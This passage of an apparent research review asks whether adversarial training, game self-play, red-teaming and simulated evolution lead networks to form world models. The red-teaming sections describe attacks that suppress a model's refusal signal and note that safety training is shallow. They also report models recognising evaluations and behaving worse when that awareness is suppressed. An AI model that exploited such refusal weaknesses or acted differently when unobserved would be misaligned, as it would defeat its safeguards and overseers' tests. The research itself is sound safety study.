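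To carry out the attack, a program calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the error, moves every pixel a small step α in that direction, and repeats:

x ← Π[x + α · sign(∇ₓL)]

The operator Π moves any pixel beyond the limit back to the limit. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the error on the altered picture, as it would with an ordinary one.

This adversary computes each attack from the classifier's weights, without learning anything or keeping a record of earlier attacks. It can therefore exploit blind spots that a self-play copy would share.

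On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' best network classified 46% of photographs correctly under their strongest attacks. Random guessing would score 10%. Resisting the attacks also required a much larger network than classifying unaltered photographs.

### Features that predict a label

A classifier never acts, and it receives the whole picture as input, so a probe that finds a dog's ears in its activations is weak evidence of a world model. A more informative question is whether the classifier relies on features of the object, such as the ears, or on patterns that merely predict the label, such as a texture too faint for people to notice.

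Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made a related distinction precise. Suppose that y is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and that a feature f assigns a number to each picture. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when the adversary makes y · f(x + δ) as low as it can on every picture. Some invented numbers show how the two can diverge, for features that are always 1 or −1:

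| Feature | Agrees with the label | Adversary can reverse it | Average without attack | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint texture | 95% of pictures | on every picture | 0.9 | −1.0 |
| Ear shape | 85% of pictures | on 5% of pictures | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training favours the texture because it predicts the label better. Adversarial training favours the ears.

To find out whether real photographs contain useful features of the fragile kind, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled. They took a picture of, say, a dog, altered it slightly until an ordinary classifier called it a cat, and labelled it "cat". People still see a dog. They trained new networks on nothing but such pictures, then tested them on unaltered pictures with the correct labels:

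| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, same wrong label for the whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% score in the last row is the most informative result, because it means that the network learned faint patterns that actually distinguish the classes. If it had learned from visible shapes, with every dog in the training set labeled "cat", it would have called real dogs cats and scored close to zero.

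Some successful attacks don't exploit such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirms that both kinds contribute to classifiers' vulnerability.

### The adversary as a filter

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple case mathematically. Each picture consists of a few measurements, which average μ in one class and −μ in the other. With independent measurements, an ordinary classifier weights each one by μ/σ², where σ² is its variance. Adversarial training leaves μ unchanged but replaces σ² with the larger value

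σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where 1/λ grows with the strength of the adversary.

Two measurements can be equally informative but differ in scale, for example if one has μ = 1 and σ² = 1 and the other has μ = 0.1 and σ² = 0.01. The ordinary classifier gives them weights of 1 and 10, so an adversary can cancel a typical picture's score by changing the measurements by about 0.2 in total. If 1/λ is 0.5, the weights become 0.54 and 0.17, and the adversary needs a change of about 1. The classifier now relies less on the second measurement, which is easier to disturb, but it has learned nothing new about either class.

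Gorton and Lewis found in 2025 that adversarial training reduces superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions to keep apart. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) attributes the reduction to the same filtering inside the network, which drops its non-robust features and so has fewer to pack. On artificial data whose non-robust features the researchers knew in advance, the network dropped exactly those. It discards the cues its adversary can forge, unlike Sterelny's deceived animal, which adds cues.

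Ilyas and colleagues found that a network could gain some robustness without adversarial training of its own. To make each training picture, they adjusted an unrelated picture until an adversarially trained network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to an original picture, such as one of a dog. A new network trained in the ordinary way on many such pictures resisted attacks much better than usual. But *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that networks trained on data filtered this way still rely on non-robust features. It suggests that robust features contain useful non-robust ones, so filtering the data often can't make a network use only robust features.

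### Reconstructing pictures from features

If a network's features describe objects, two pictures that produce the same features should show similar things. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) by changing one picture's pixels until the network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to a second picture.

When a picture was changed until its features in an ordinary network nearly matched a target's, the result usually still looked like the original picture. With an adversarially trained network, the result came to resemble the target, even for kinds of object absent from the training data. The changes needed were far larger than those the network had trained to resist, so training against tiny changes had altered the features well beyond that range.

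Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with human judges in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an artificial picture or sound that produces almost the same activity in one layer of a network as a natural one. The researchers generated metamers for many networks, starting from random noise, and asked people to sort the pictures into 16 categories.

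People did little better than chance at recognising metamers from the last layers of ordinary networks. Many of these images looked like noise, though the networks still classified them as the original object. Adversarial training made the metamers significantly easier to recognise. Training with random changes of the same size did not give the same benefit, so the improvement came from the adversary's choice of changes rather than from practice with altered pictures in general. Casper and colleagues' experiment with simulated runners had no such control with random changes.

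Even so, people could not fully recognise the late-layer metamers of any network, and greater robustness did not reliably make metamers easier to recognise. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two networks made more robust by changes to their design. The two were equally robust, but people recognised one network's metamers much more easily.

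Other networks also often failed to recognise metamers from ordinary networks. They recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more often, which suggests that the training removes some of a network's peculiarities. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from V4 and IT, two visual areas of the macaque brain. Networks trained in similar ways closely resembled one another, but they were no closer to the macaque's responses than ordinary networks were.

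Passing a metamer test proves little by itself because, as Feather and colleagues point out, a system that merely copied its input would pass. Such a system would also allow perfect reconstruction in Engstrom and colleagues' test. These results show that adversarially trained networks ignore fewer of the differences that people notice, but not that they represent objects as people do.

### Robust features that don't belong to the object

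A feature can be robust without belonging to the object. If most pictures of cows show a meadow, the meadow predicts the label, and small changes to the pixels can't turn it into a beach. So adversarial training of this kind does not push a classifier to stop relying on the meadow. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that adversarial training can make networks less reliable on some image datasets that differ from the training data.

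Adversarial training could also make a network's representation of an object less complete, because a faint pattern that the network learns to ignore may be a real property of the object. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that fragile but predictive features are common in medical images. Some of them might be signs of disease, and a network that ignored those would lose information about the patient.

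Which features survive adversarial training depends on how the designers choose S, the set of changes the adversary may make to an image. Ilyas and colleagues call vulnerability to adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon" because people decide which changes shouldn't matter. They argue that an animal's tail is no more natural to a classifier than any other predictive pattern.

Accuracy under attack also doesn't fully measure how a network has changed internally. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) studied small networks that classify handwritten digits. Adversarial training reorganised their internal activity, but ranking the defences by accuracy under attack could reverse the order given by how stable that activity was.

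### Objects inside a generator

In a generative adversarial network, the adversary is a critic that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. The generator receives only random numbers as input, so any knowledge of rooms or buildings must come from training. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) note in *GAN Dissection* that a generator's internal activity must contain the information needed to draw whatever appears in the picture. They therefore asked whether particular units encode particular objects and cause them to appear.

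"GAN Dissection" found units whose activity matched the location of objects such as tables across different colours, shapes and viewpoints. Switching off 20 of 512 units removed most of the people from generated conference rooms, and switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or windows. Switching off the units for tables or chairs only made those objects smaller or sparser, perhaps because every conference room in the training data had them.

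Bau and colleagues also took 20 units associated with doors and switched them on at chosen points in pictures of churches. A door of suitable size, material and style appeared when the point was on a building, but none appeared when it was in the sky or on a tree. The generator had evidently learned where doors belong, although the researchers couldn't explain how later layers suppressed the misplaced ones.

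In one comparison, the critic also received a measure of how much the pictures in a batch varied, and the number of object, part and material types with matching units in the generator rose by more than 40%. So what the critic can detect affects what the generator encodes. The comparison doesn't show that the generator needs a critic to encode objects.

### Depth with and without a critic

Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, looked for three-dimensional structure in StyleGAN, another generator trained against a critic. StyleGAN generates each image G(w) from an internal code w. They found a single offset d such that, for every scene StyleGAN generates, G(w + d) is a depth map of that scene. Other offsets produce the orientation of surfaces, their colour without lighting, or the shading.

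StyleGAN's training data contained no depth maps. As a control, Bhattad and colleagues searched for an offset that would swap the left and right halves of a picture. They found none, so the method can't extract just any image.

Generated scenes have no true depths, so the researchers compared the maps with estimates from a specialist program, ZoeDepth. StyleGAN's average error was 0.102, compared with 0.124 to 0.139 for other specialist programs. But ZoeDepth had also guided the search for the offset, which gave StyleGAN an advantage. StyleGAN did worse on surface orientation, with an error of 0.083 compared with about 0.050 for the other programs. The experiment shows that depth information can be extracted from StyleGAN, but not that StyleGAN uses this information to generate ordinary images.

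Diffusion models provide the comparison without a critic. They learn to remove noise that programmers have added to pictures, then generate new pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, trained linear probes on the noise-removing network in Stable Diffusion:

| Test | Trained network | Randomised network |
|---|---|---|
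| Overlap with the main object (1 is perfect) | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Error in relative depth (0 is perfect) | 0.47 | 0.95 |

The probes were already almost as accurate at step 5 of 15, when the picture still looked like noise to a person. Chen and colleagues then edited the represented position of the main object during those early steps. The object moved accordingly in the finished picture, where its median overlap with the new position was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the baseline. Editing the represented depth also changed the depth of the finished scene. This is better evidence than the StyleGAN experiment that a network uses its representation of depth.

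Stable Diffusion also has a separate network that compresses pictures, which its developers did train partly against a critic. But Chen and colleagues found only weak depth information in that network, with an error of 0.84 even at the last step. The critic is therefore an unlikely source of the depth information in the noise-removing network.

Later studies also found that image networks don't need a critic to learn scene properties such as depth. *Generative Models* (2023) recovered depth, surface orientation and shading from several kinds of generator with one method, using as few as 250 labelled pictures. *DiffusionBrowser* (2025) found that such properties emerge early in a newer type of diffusion model. *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers* (2026) cites studies that found some three-dimensional information in DINOv2, a network that doesn't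 generate pictures.

These results still depend on the baselines the probes are compared with. When *Geometry Without Coordinates* (2026) replaced Stable Diffusion's features with random noise of the same dimensions, its probe's score fell from 0.36–0.65 to about 0.08. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) calls for a harder comparison, with an equally flexible probe applied to the diffusion model's implicit estimate of the finished result at each step. A probe of the model's internal activity may find nothing that this second probe couldn't.

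### Pictures without actions

Networks trained against an adversary can learn state representations that cover objects, depth and surfaces. Training against a critic is one of several ways to produce these representations in generators. The adversary has a more specific effect on classifiers, because it changes which features they rely on in a way that random disturbances don't.

None of this is evidence for or against transition models, because the training contains no transitions. A classifier's label doesn't change the picture, and the next picture is unrelated to the previous one, so the classifier's outputs have no consequences for it to predict.

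A generator's steps are stages in drawing one scene, not successive moments within it, although they can look like transitions. Bau and colleagues' generator encodes that doors belong on buildings, which is a fact about how scenes are composed. It could encode this fully without any information about what happens when someone opens a door.

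## Language models in strategic games and red-team training

A language model's moves in a game affect what happens next, unlike an image classifier's labels, and an opponent's cards or strategy may be hidden. Red-team training also involves an opponent, the attacker who writes the prompts. Studies of language models in games examine what the models encode about their opponents and whether they use that information, while research on red-team training mostly examines what models encode about the requests.

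### What models encode about an opponent

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three openly available language models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They didn't train the models to play. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent repeatedly chose between two actions, and the opponent's choices followed fixed probabilities that the model had to infer. The other two games were a three-player, 20-card version of poker and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and tries to hide this.

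The researchers trained linear probes to read hidden facts from the models' internal activity just before each action, and also asked the models for those facts directly. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for four of the five facts tested, including the opponent's strategy and an opponent's card. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, which the researchers had to read with a cruder method.

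They then trained the same kind of linear predictor on the raw information in the prompt. It nearly matched the probe only for the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past actions. It stayed near chance at predicting the game's equilibrium and which of two types of opponent the model was facing. For the equilibrium and the opponent's type, the models had therefore computed something that a weighted sum of the inputs could not produce.

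These internal estimates were less reliable when they depended on several steps. When the prompt stated two candidate strategies, probes on the larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had different strategies for "red" and "blue" rounds. When the types differed only in their payoffs, so that the model had to derive each type's strategy, accuracy was sometimes close to chance.

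Sobotka and colleagues also checked whether the estimates changed as a belief state should. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 70% of the time and another plays it 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, seeing A should raise the log odds of the first type by

log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

In the simplest game, Llama's internal estimates changed by about the right amount at first, but too little later. The correlation between the models' updates and the correct ones fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in that game, and by the third turn in the other two. The models evidently hold something like a belief state early in a game but don't maintain it well.

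### From belief to action

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the models' estimates of their opponents affect how the models play. They altered the models' internal activity along the direction each probe had found, then compared the resulting play with play in games where the altered fact was true. In the simplest game, this moved the model's choices towards the expected ones in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In poker, gpt-oss's choices moved in the expected direction only about half the time. The internal estimates therefore have only a little influence on play.

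The payoffs show that the models left much of this information unused. In the simplest game, a program that chose the best reply to the probe's estimate of the opponent's strategy would have earned more than the model in about 95% of games. For Llama, this program would have gained 96.2% of the improvement available to a player who knew the true strategy. Llama itself closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play.

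A bias towards one letter explains part of the loss. Llama often gave the best reply a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled "A", but a much lower probability when it was labelled "B". Llama still preferred "A" when the researchers changed the order of the options. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' play considerably, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

One result suggests that good play may sometimes not require a model of the opponent. The larger models chose the best reply most often in the condition where probes were worst at identifying the opponent's type. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the past actions and payoffs in the prompt, without first inferring the opponent's type. That would be closer to a reactive policy. However, the prompts in the three conditions also differed in other ways.

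The gap between belief and action may be smaller in newer models. The researchers could compare only GPT-5.4 mini's stated beliefs with its play, because its internal activity is not public. The gap largely disappeared in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

### Training a model to track its opponent

If models infer too little about their opponents, they could be trained to infer more. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tried this in *Beyond Successful Play*, using a two-choice version of hide-and-seek in which the seeker wins by matching the opponent's choice and the hider wins by avoiding it. The simplest opponents learned how often the player chose each option, and the more advanced ones also modelled how the player might be learning about them. Because the opponents were programs, the researchers could calculate their true expectations and the exact probability of their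 next choice.

They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of winning choices. Against the most advanced training opponent, its average score as seeker over 50 rounds was −13.5 before this training and +2.3 afterwards. As hider it improved from −14.4 to −1.2, so it still lost slightly more often than it won. A related version that wrote a prediction before choosing also played better. But on a small set of recorded games, its implied probabilities for the opponent's next choice were less accurate than a constant answer of 0.5. This is possible because a player in this game, as in matching pennies, only needs to know which choice is more likely.

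The researchers then trained two versions on the opponent's probabilities themselves. One learned to predict only the probability of the next choice. The other had to write out the opponent's internal state, a list of up to 37 numbers, and then the probability. Both received the opponent's type and settings. The errors below are mean squared errors on 60 new games:

| Predictor | Error |
|---|---|
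| Qwen2.5-7B before this training | 0.081 |
| Trained on probability alone | 0.010 |
| Trained on state and probability | 0.098 |
| Constant answer of 0.5 | 0.059 |

Training the model to track the opponent's state made its predictions worse than no training did. About 3% of its answers were invalid and received the maximum penalty, but the error on its valid answers alone was still 0.070.

This result is weak evidence against state tracking in general. Xie and colleagues trained each version from only one random seed, and the state-tracking version had to write far more numbers than the other. It learned from correct earlier states but in the test had to rely on states it had written itself, so mistakes could accumulate. An attempt to correct this problem failed, so the researchers tested the state-tracking version from step 50 of its training and the other version from step 500. This way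 of teaching a model to track state failed, but a better procedure might succeed.

When the researchers withheld the opponent's type and settings, the successful version's error rose from 0.012 to 0.052 on a new set of games. Further training in which half the examples omitted this information reduced the error by about 32% compared with the same amount of training that always included it. The gain was uneven, and predictions about the simplest learning opponent became worse.

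GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, had a similar difficulty. Its reports of what the opponent expected were less accurate than giving the same answer every time. When the researchers gave it the opponent's true expectation, the share of best replies among its 54 decisions rose from 66.7% to 96.3%.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Sobotka and colleagues that models hold good estimates but use them badly, but the two studies measured different things. Xie and colleagues examined only what the models wrote, and the models' internal activity may have contained better estimates. The opponents in their study also adapted to the player, while those in the simplest game used by Sobotka and colleagues didn't. Neither study compared models trained with and without an opponent.

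### Self-play with language games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a negotiation game. One model played both sides, wrote out its reasoning before each move and learned from the results. On eight benchmarks of mathematics and other reasoning that were not part of this training, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model reached 39.7%.

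Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that didn't learn. Training against an opponent that moved at random failed, and training against fixed language models stopped helping once the learner had found ways to exploit them. The researchers conclude that an opponent that keeps improving forces a model to develop genuine reasoning. But the opponents also differed in difficulty. After 16 training steps, the learner had won none of its games against a fixed Gemini model, while a self-play learner wins about half its games because it plays against itself. The advantage of self-play could come from practice against an evenly matched opponent, whether or not that opponent adapts to the learner's weaknesses.

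To explain the transfer to mathematics, the researchers had another language model classify the written reasoning. Late in training, the trained model worked through separate cases in 72% of the game records and 71% of the mathematics solutions. In poker, it often compared the chips it would lose by folding with those it could expect to lose by calling. If that calculation determines its move, the model is using a small transition model written out in its reasoning.

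Written reasoning doesn't always determine the move. In an analysis by Xie and colleagues, an untrained Qwen model playing as seeker named a best action that fitted its own prediction of the opponent in only 394 of 1,000 decisions. Self-play can also remove the reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained a model without correcting for the difference in average results between the two player roles, its written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, even though the model still faced an improving opponent.

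Two later projects make it harder to credit the gains to competition. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B by self-play on different games, including a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which the players cooperate. Working alone on reasoning benchmarks, the models had these average scores:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 60.7% |
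| Tic-tac-toe | 63.5% |
| Three-card poker | 61.4% |
| Cooperative Hanabi | 62.1% |

The cooperative game, which had no adversary, helped slightly more than poker did. The differences are too small to rank the games, but the results suggest that an adversary isn't necessary for this kind of gain.

In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to create 26 new competitive games. They first trained smaller models to imitate a larger one playing these games against itself, then trained the smaller models further through self-play. For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation raised the average on 13 benchmarks from 45.5% to 62.5%, and self-play added another 2.4 points. Imitating the same large model on ordinary reasoning problems instead of games raised the average to 60.8%. Across the four models tested, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points, so most of the improvement came before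 self-play began.

All three projects mainly report scores, though SPIRAL and MARSHAL also analyze what the models wrote. None reports probes or interventions on the trained networks. Better mathematics scores show that something useful carried over, but it could be a habit of working through cases, which doesn't require a model of any opponent.

### Inside a model trained on tic-tac-toe

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) is the closest study of internal activity. Nagar and Tan used reinforcement learning to train three small language models on tic-tac-toe, but without an opponent. A program calculated the best moves for every position, and the models received a reward for choosing one. After training, the models chose a best move 27–76% of the time, depending on the model and conditions, compared with 0.4–8.0% for the original models using the same answer format.

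Nagar and Tan used sparse dictionaries to track changes in the models' internal activity during training. In the middle layers of the best model, positions became much easier to separate by how far the game had progressed, which can be worked out by counting the marks in the prompt. Strategic situations, such as a threat that the player must block, remained much less prominent. They conclude that training changed which features dominated, without adding or removing information about these concepts.

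Two behavioural tests fit this conclusion. Rotating or reflecting the board should rotate or reflect the chosen move in the same way, but the best model's moves matched only about 57% of the time. The models also played normally on boards that no legal game could reach. Probes could distinguish these boards from legal ones perfectly, so the models encoded a difference that didn't affect their moves.

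The training method may explain some of this. The best moves already took the opponent's replies into account, much as the search results did for Leela's chess network, but the models had to choose only one move at a time. SPIRAL's models, by contrast, learned tic-tac-toe by playing whole games against themselves. Researchers could test whether playing against an opponent leads a language model to represent threats and forced replies by applying the same dictionaries and probes to models trained each way, from the same starting point and with equal practice.

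### Harmfulness and refusal

In red-team training, the equivalent of a winning move is usually refusing a harmful request. A model could learn this by recognising harm or by associating certain kinds of prompt with refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found one direction in a model's internal activity that encodes whether a request is harmful and another that encodes whether the model is about to refuse.

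In intervention experiments, pushing a model's internal activity along the harmfulness direction led it to treat harmless requests as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing whether the model classified the request as harmful. Some attacks that get harmful answers weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. Further training that made models accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal.

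A model can thus represent that a request is harmful and still comply, much as Llama can encode an opponent's strategy and still play the wrong action. The harmfulness signal has some features of a decoupled representation, because it persists when the response changes. But Zhao and colleagues didn't compare models trained with and without a red team, so we can't tell from their results where the signal came from. A model may learn to distinguish harmful requests before any safety training, since ordinary text contains much about what people consider harmful. Red-team training might then mainly strengthen the connection between the harmfulness signal and refusal.

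Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found evidence that this connection is often shallow. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), they compared safety-trained models with the same models without that training, and found that the two differed most in the first few words of their answers to harmful requests. When an answer starts with words of refusal, even a model without safety training tends to continue the refusal, so learning a few opening words is enough to make a model look much safer.

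This shortcut resembles the ones available in games, where training rewards the right choice whether or not a model of the situation produced it. Qi and colleagues also trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, and these models resisted several kinds of attack better. Their safety training affected more of the answer, but that alone doesn't show that the models understood harm better.

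The training examples also affect which shortcuts work. If every prompt containing the word "kill" is an attack, a model can learn to refuse whenever the word appears. That rule fails if the training also includes a question about how to kill a frozen computer program and rewards a helpful answer. The harmless requests in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, which keep the defender from refusing everything, can also rule out such shortcuts, but only to the extent that they share surface cues with harmful requests. An attacker that learns can help by finding harmful requests that lack those cues.

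### Awareness of being tested

A model trained against a red team might learn to represent its opponent, the tester, as well as the request. The basic objective does little to encourage this, because a harmful request calls for the same refusal whether it comes from a tester or a member of the public. As in Nayebi's theorems, a learner need not distinguish situations that require the same action. But test prompts may have an artificial style that real requests lack. If that style predicts which prompts to refuse, learning to recognise a test could be easier than learning to recognise harm.

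Models can recognise many tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. The researchers asked the question explicitly, so these scores don't show how often the models consider it on their own.

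Awareness of being evaluated can also increase without red-team training. During one OpenAI training run that trained capabilities instead, the measured rate of this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. A more capable model may be better at noticing that a scenario is contrived, just as it is better at drawing other conclusions from a text.

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety report published with the model, the model remarked in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal features related to this awareness, misaligned behaviour increased in some tests. The model's good results in those tests therefore depended partly on its representation of being tested.

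Adversarial training has sometimes taught a model to recognise its tests better, but the model may have learned only a label for a type of situation. A model of the tester would also include what the tester is looking for and how the tester's next prompt would depend on the answer. Researchers could test for this with the methods that Sobotka and colleagues applied to card players. They would probe the model for an estimate of a red team's hidden goal over a long conversation and check whether that estimate changes correctly as new prompts arrive.

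## Simulated evolution, animal evidence and the comparison with machine training

Researchers cannot rerun the evolution of animals without the deception that Sterelny thinks made representation worthwhile, but they can evolve simple agents on a computer, choose what the agents face and record everything that happens inside them.

### Catching falling blocks

In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) evolved agents for a task without an opponent. An agent sits at the bottom of a 20-by-20 grid whose left and right edges join. A block falls diagonally, one row and one column at each step. The agent can move one square left or right, and it should catch blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide.

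The agent's four upward-facing sensors have a two-square gap in the middle, and five of the eight possible readings fit a small block, a large block or no block at all. The agent can tell which way a block is moving only by comparing readings from different moments. The task therefore requires memory, although no opponent is trying to mislead the agent.

Each generation had 100 controllers, and each controller faced all 80 combinations of starting position, block size and direction. Controllers that made more correct decisions left more mutated copies of themselves. The researchers ran the simulation 200 times with neural networks and 200 times with "Markov brains", networks of on-off nodes connected by logic gates. Each run lasted 10,000 generations. The wiring could evolve in both types of controller.

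To measure representation, Marstaller and colleagues calculated how much a controller's memory adds to what its sensors currently register. If W is the state of the world, M the state of the controller's internal nodes and S the sensor reading, the measure is

R = I(W; M | S) = Σ p(w, m, s) log₂ [ p(w, m | s) / (p(w | s) p(m | s)) ]

summed over all combinations of the three. R is the number of bits that M gives about W to someone who already knows S. A camera that stores only its present picture has an R of zero. Suppose instead that the sensors are blank and a block is equally likely to be moving left or right. A memory that always holds the correct direction has an R of 1 bit, and one that is right 90% of the time has an R of 0.53.

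R can also detect information that a probe of the memory alone would miss. For example, an agent might remember only which column the block was in a moment ago. On its own, that column gives no information about the block's direction, but combined with the current column it gives the direction exactly.

The researchers described the world by four yes-or-no facts: whether any sensor was active, and the block's side, size and direction. R rose with fitness, on average, in both kinds of controller, but they differed in other ways:

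| | Neural networks | Markov brains |
|---|---|---|
| Runs ending with a perfect score | 0 of 200 | 18 of 200 |
| Correlation between final fitness and R | −0.10 (not significant) | 0.55 |
| How well the latest sensor reading predicted the next action | Slightly better over time | Worse over time, after an early rise |

The last row suggests that the Markov brains came to rely on their memory when acting. A more direct test would be to change the stored direction and check whether the agent then moved to the wrong place.

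Among the neural networks, those with a higher R at the end were no better at the task. Marstaller and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which neural networks with fixed wiring improved while R stayed about the same. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, suggest this is because a recurrent network feeds its own activity back into itself, so it probably holds some information about the past before it evolves. Evolution then only has to put that information to use.

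Even a genuine increase in R might not help the agent. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (2026) gives an example with four states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose they are equally likely and the task is to name the first digit. A representation that separates 00 and 01 from 10 and 11 holds 1 bit and is always sufficient. One that merges 00 with 10 but keeps 01 and 11 separate holds 1.5 bits, yet an agent using it would be right only 75% of the time.

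Hintze and colleagues also found that Markov brains stored most of the information about each fact in a few nodes, while recurrent networks spread it over nearly all their nodes. When they replaced some sensor readings with random ones, the Markov brains' performance fell least. They connect this to the way adversarial examples fool image classifiers, but random noise is a much weaker test than an adversarial attack. The controllers also differed in more than how they stored information.

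The block-catching experiments are good evidence that a state representation can evolve without an adversary when sensors are ambiguous and the task depends on the past. R doesn't measure whether the agents also had a transition model.

### Success with no evident model

A small change to the task can remove the need for memory. In Randall Beer's original version, an evolved agent had to tell circles from diamonds as they fell straight down. Marstaller and colleagues point out that once such an agent's network has settled into the state for "circle" or "diamond", that state can directly make the agent stay or move away. The agent doesn't need to remember where the object was, because the object will land directly below that point.

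The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined still simpler machines in his book *Vehicles*. One has two light sensors, each wired to the motor on the opposite side. Light on the left speeds up the right wheel, so the vehicle turns towards the light and charges at it. An observer might call the vehicle aggressive, although two wires between its sensors and motors are enough to produce this behaviour. The vehicles were thought experiments, so they show what simple wiring can do but are not evidence of what evolution produces.

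Virgo and colleagues cite both as apparent counterexamples to the claim that a good regulator needs a model. Their own theorem attributes a model to a successful agent, but that model may be trivial and needn't help the vehicle predict anything.

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) evolved much more elaborate behaviour in agents with no memory. Their simulations, run at Harvard's Kempner Institute, can hold 60,000 agents or more at a time. No agent receives a score. An agent that gathers enough food and water can produce a copy of itself with small random changes to its network's weights, and one that runs out of either dies.

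In one world, agents started in and around the sea. Many wandered inland and died there, which left more and more food on the land and less in the water. Populations without a compass sense usually died out, while those with one often evolved to travel inland, eat and return to the sea.

World size mattered too. Four worlds of 512 × 512 squares have the same total area as 64 worlds of 128 × 128. With a compass, the agents evolved these trips in all four large worlds and no population died out, while many populations in the small worlds died out. In *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), the project's leader, Aaron Walsman, explains that a larger population is less likely to be wiped out early and has more time to recover.

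Some agents could also attack one another and eat what their victims left behind. In a 512 × 512 ocean, agents that could see the squares around them averaged 0.75 kills per attack, compared with 0.31 for blind agents. Their population was also more than twice as large. The comparison is imperfect because blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where attacks succeed more easily.

An agent with no memory can make a return journey because its sensors register how much water it is carrying. A rule such as "when water is low, go west" would be enough. Lack of memory doesn't rule out look-ahead, since Leela's network computes future moves within a single pass, but these agents' networks have only two hidden layers of 64 units, and nobody has examined what they encode. Competition among evolving rivals did produce hunting, even though the agents couldn't remember where their prey had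 been.

### Opponents that evolve

Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano studied competition more directly in the 1990s by coevolving two small wheeled robots. The predator had a camera, while the prey had only short-range sensors but could move twice as fast. The populations tended to cycle through strategies rather than keep improving. A hunting tactic would spread, prey that could escape it would replace the others, and the predators would change tactics. Eventually the prey lost their defence against the original tactic, which became effective again.

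Nolfi and Floreano concluded that a simple strategy that mutation can easily change is sometimes better than a complex one that works against many opponents. A lineage of simple robots can adapt to its opponents by evolving, without any robot needing to represent what its opponent is like.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a project by MIT and the company Sakana AI, reduced this kind of cycling by keeping old opponents in the competition. Its agents are short programs called warriors, which share one computer memory in the game Core War and try to make one another crash. A language model proposes changes to a warrior's code, and the researchers keep the versions that fight best. Each round produces a new warrior to defeat the winners of earlier rounds, which stay unchanged.

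Kumar and colleagues counted every cycle in which warrior A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They found 77% fewer when each new warrior faced up to ten earlier winners instead of only the latest.

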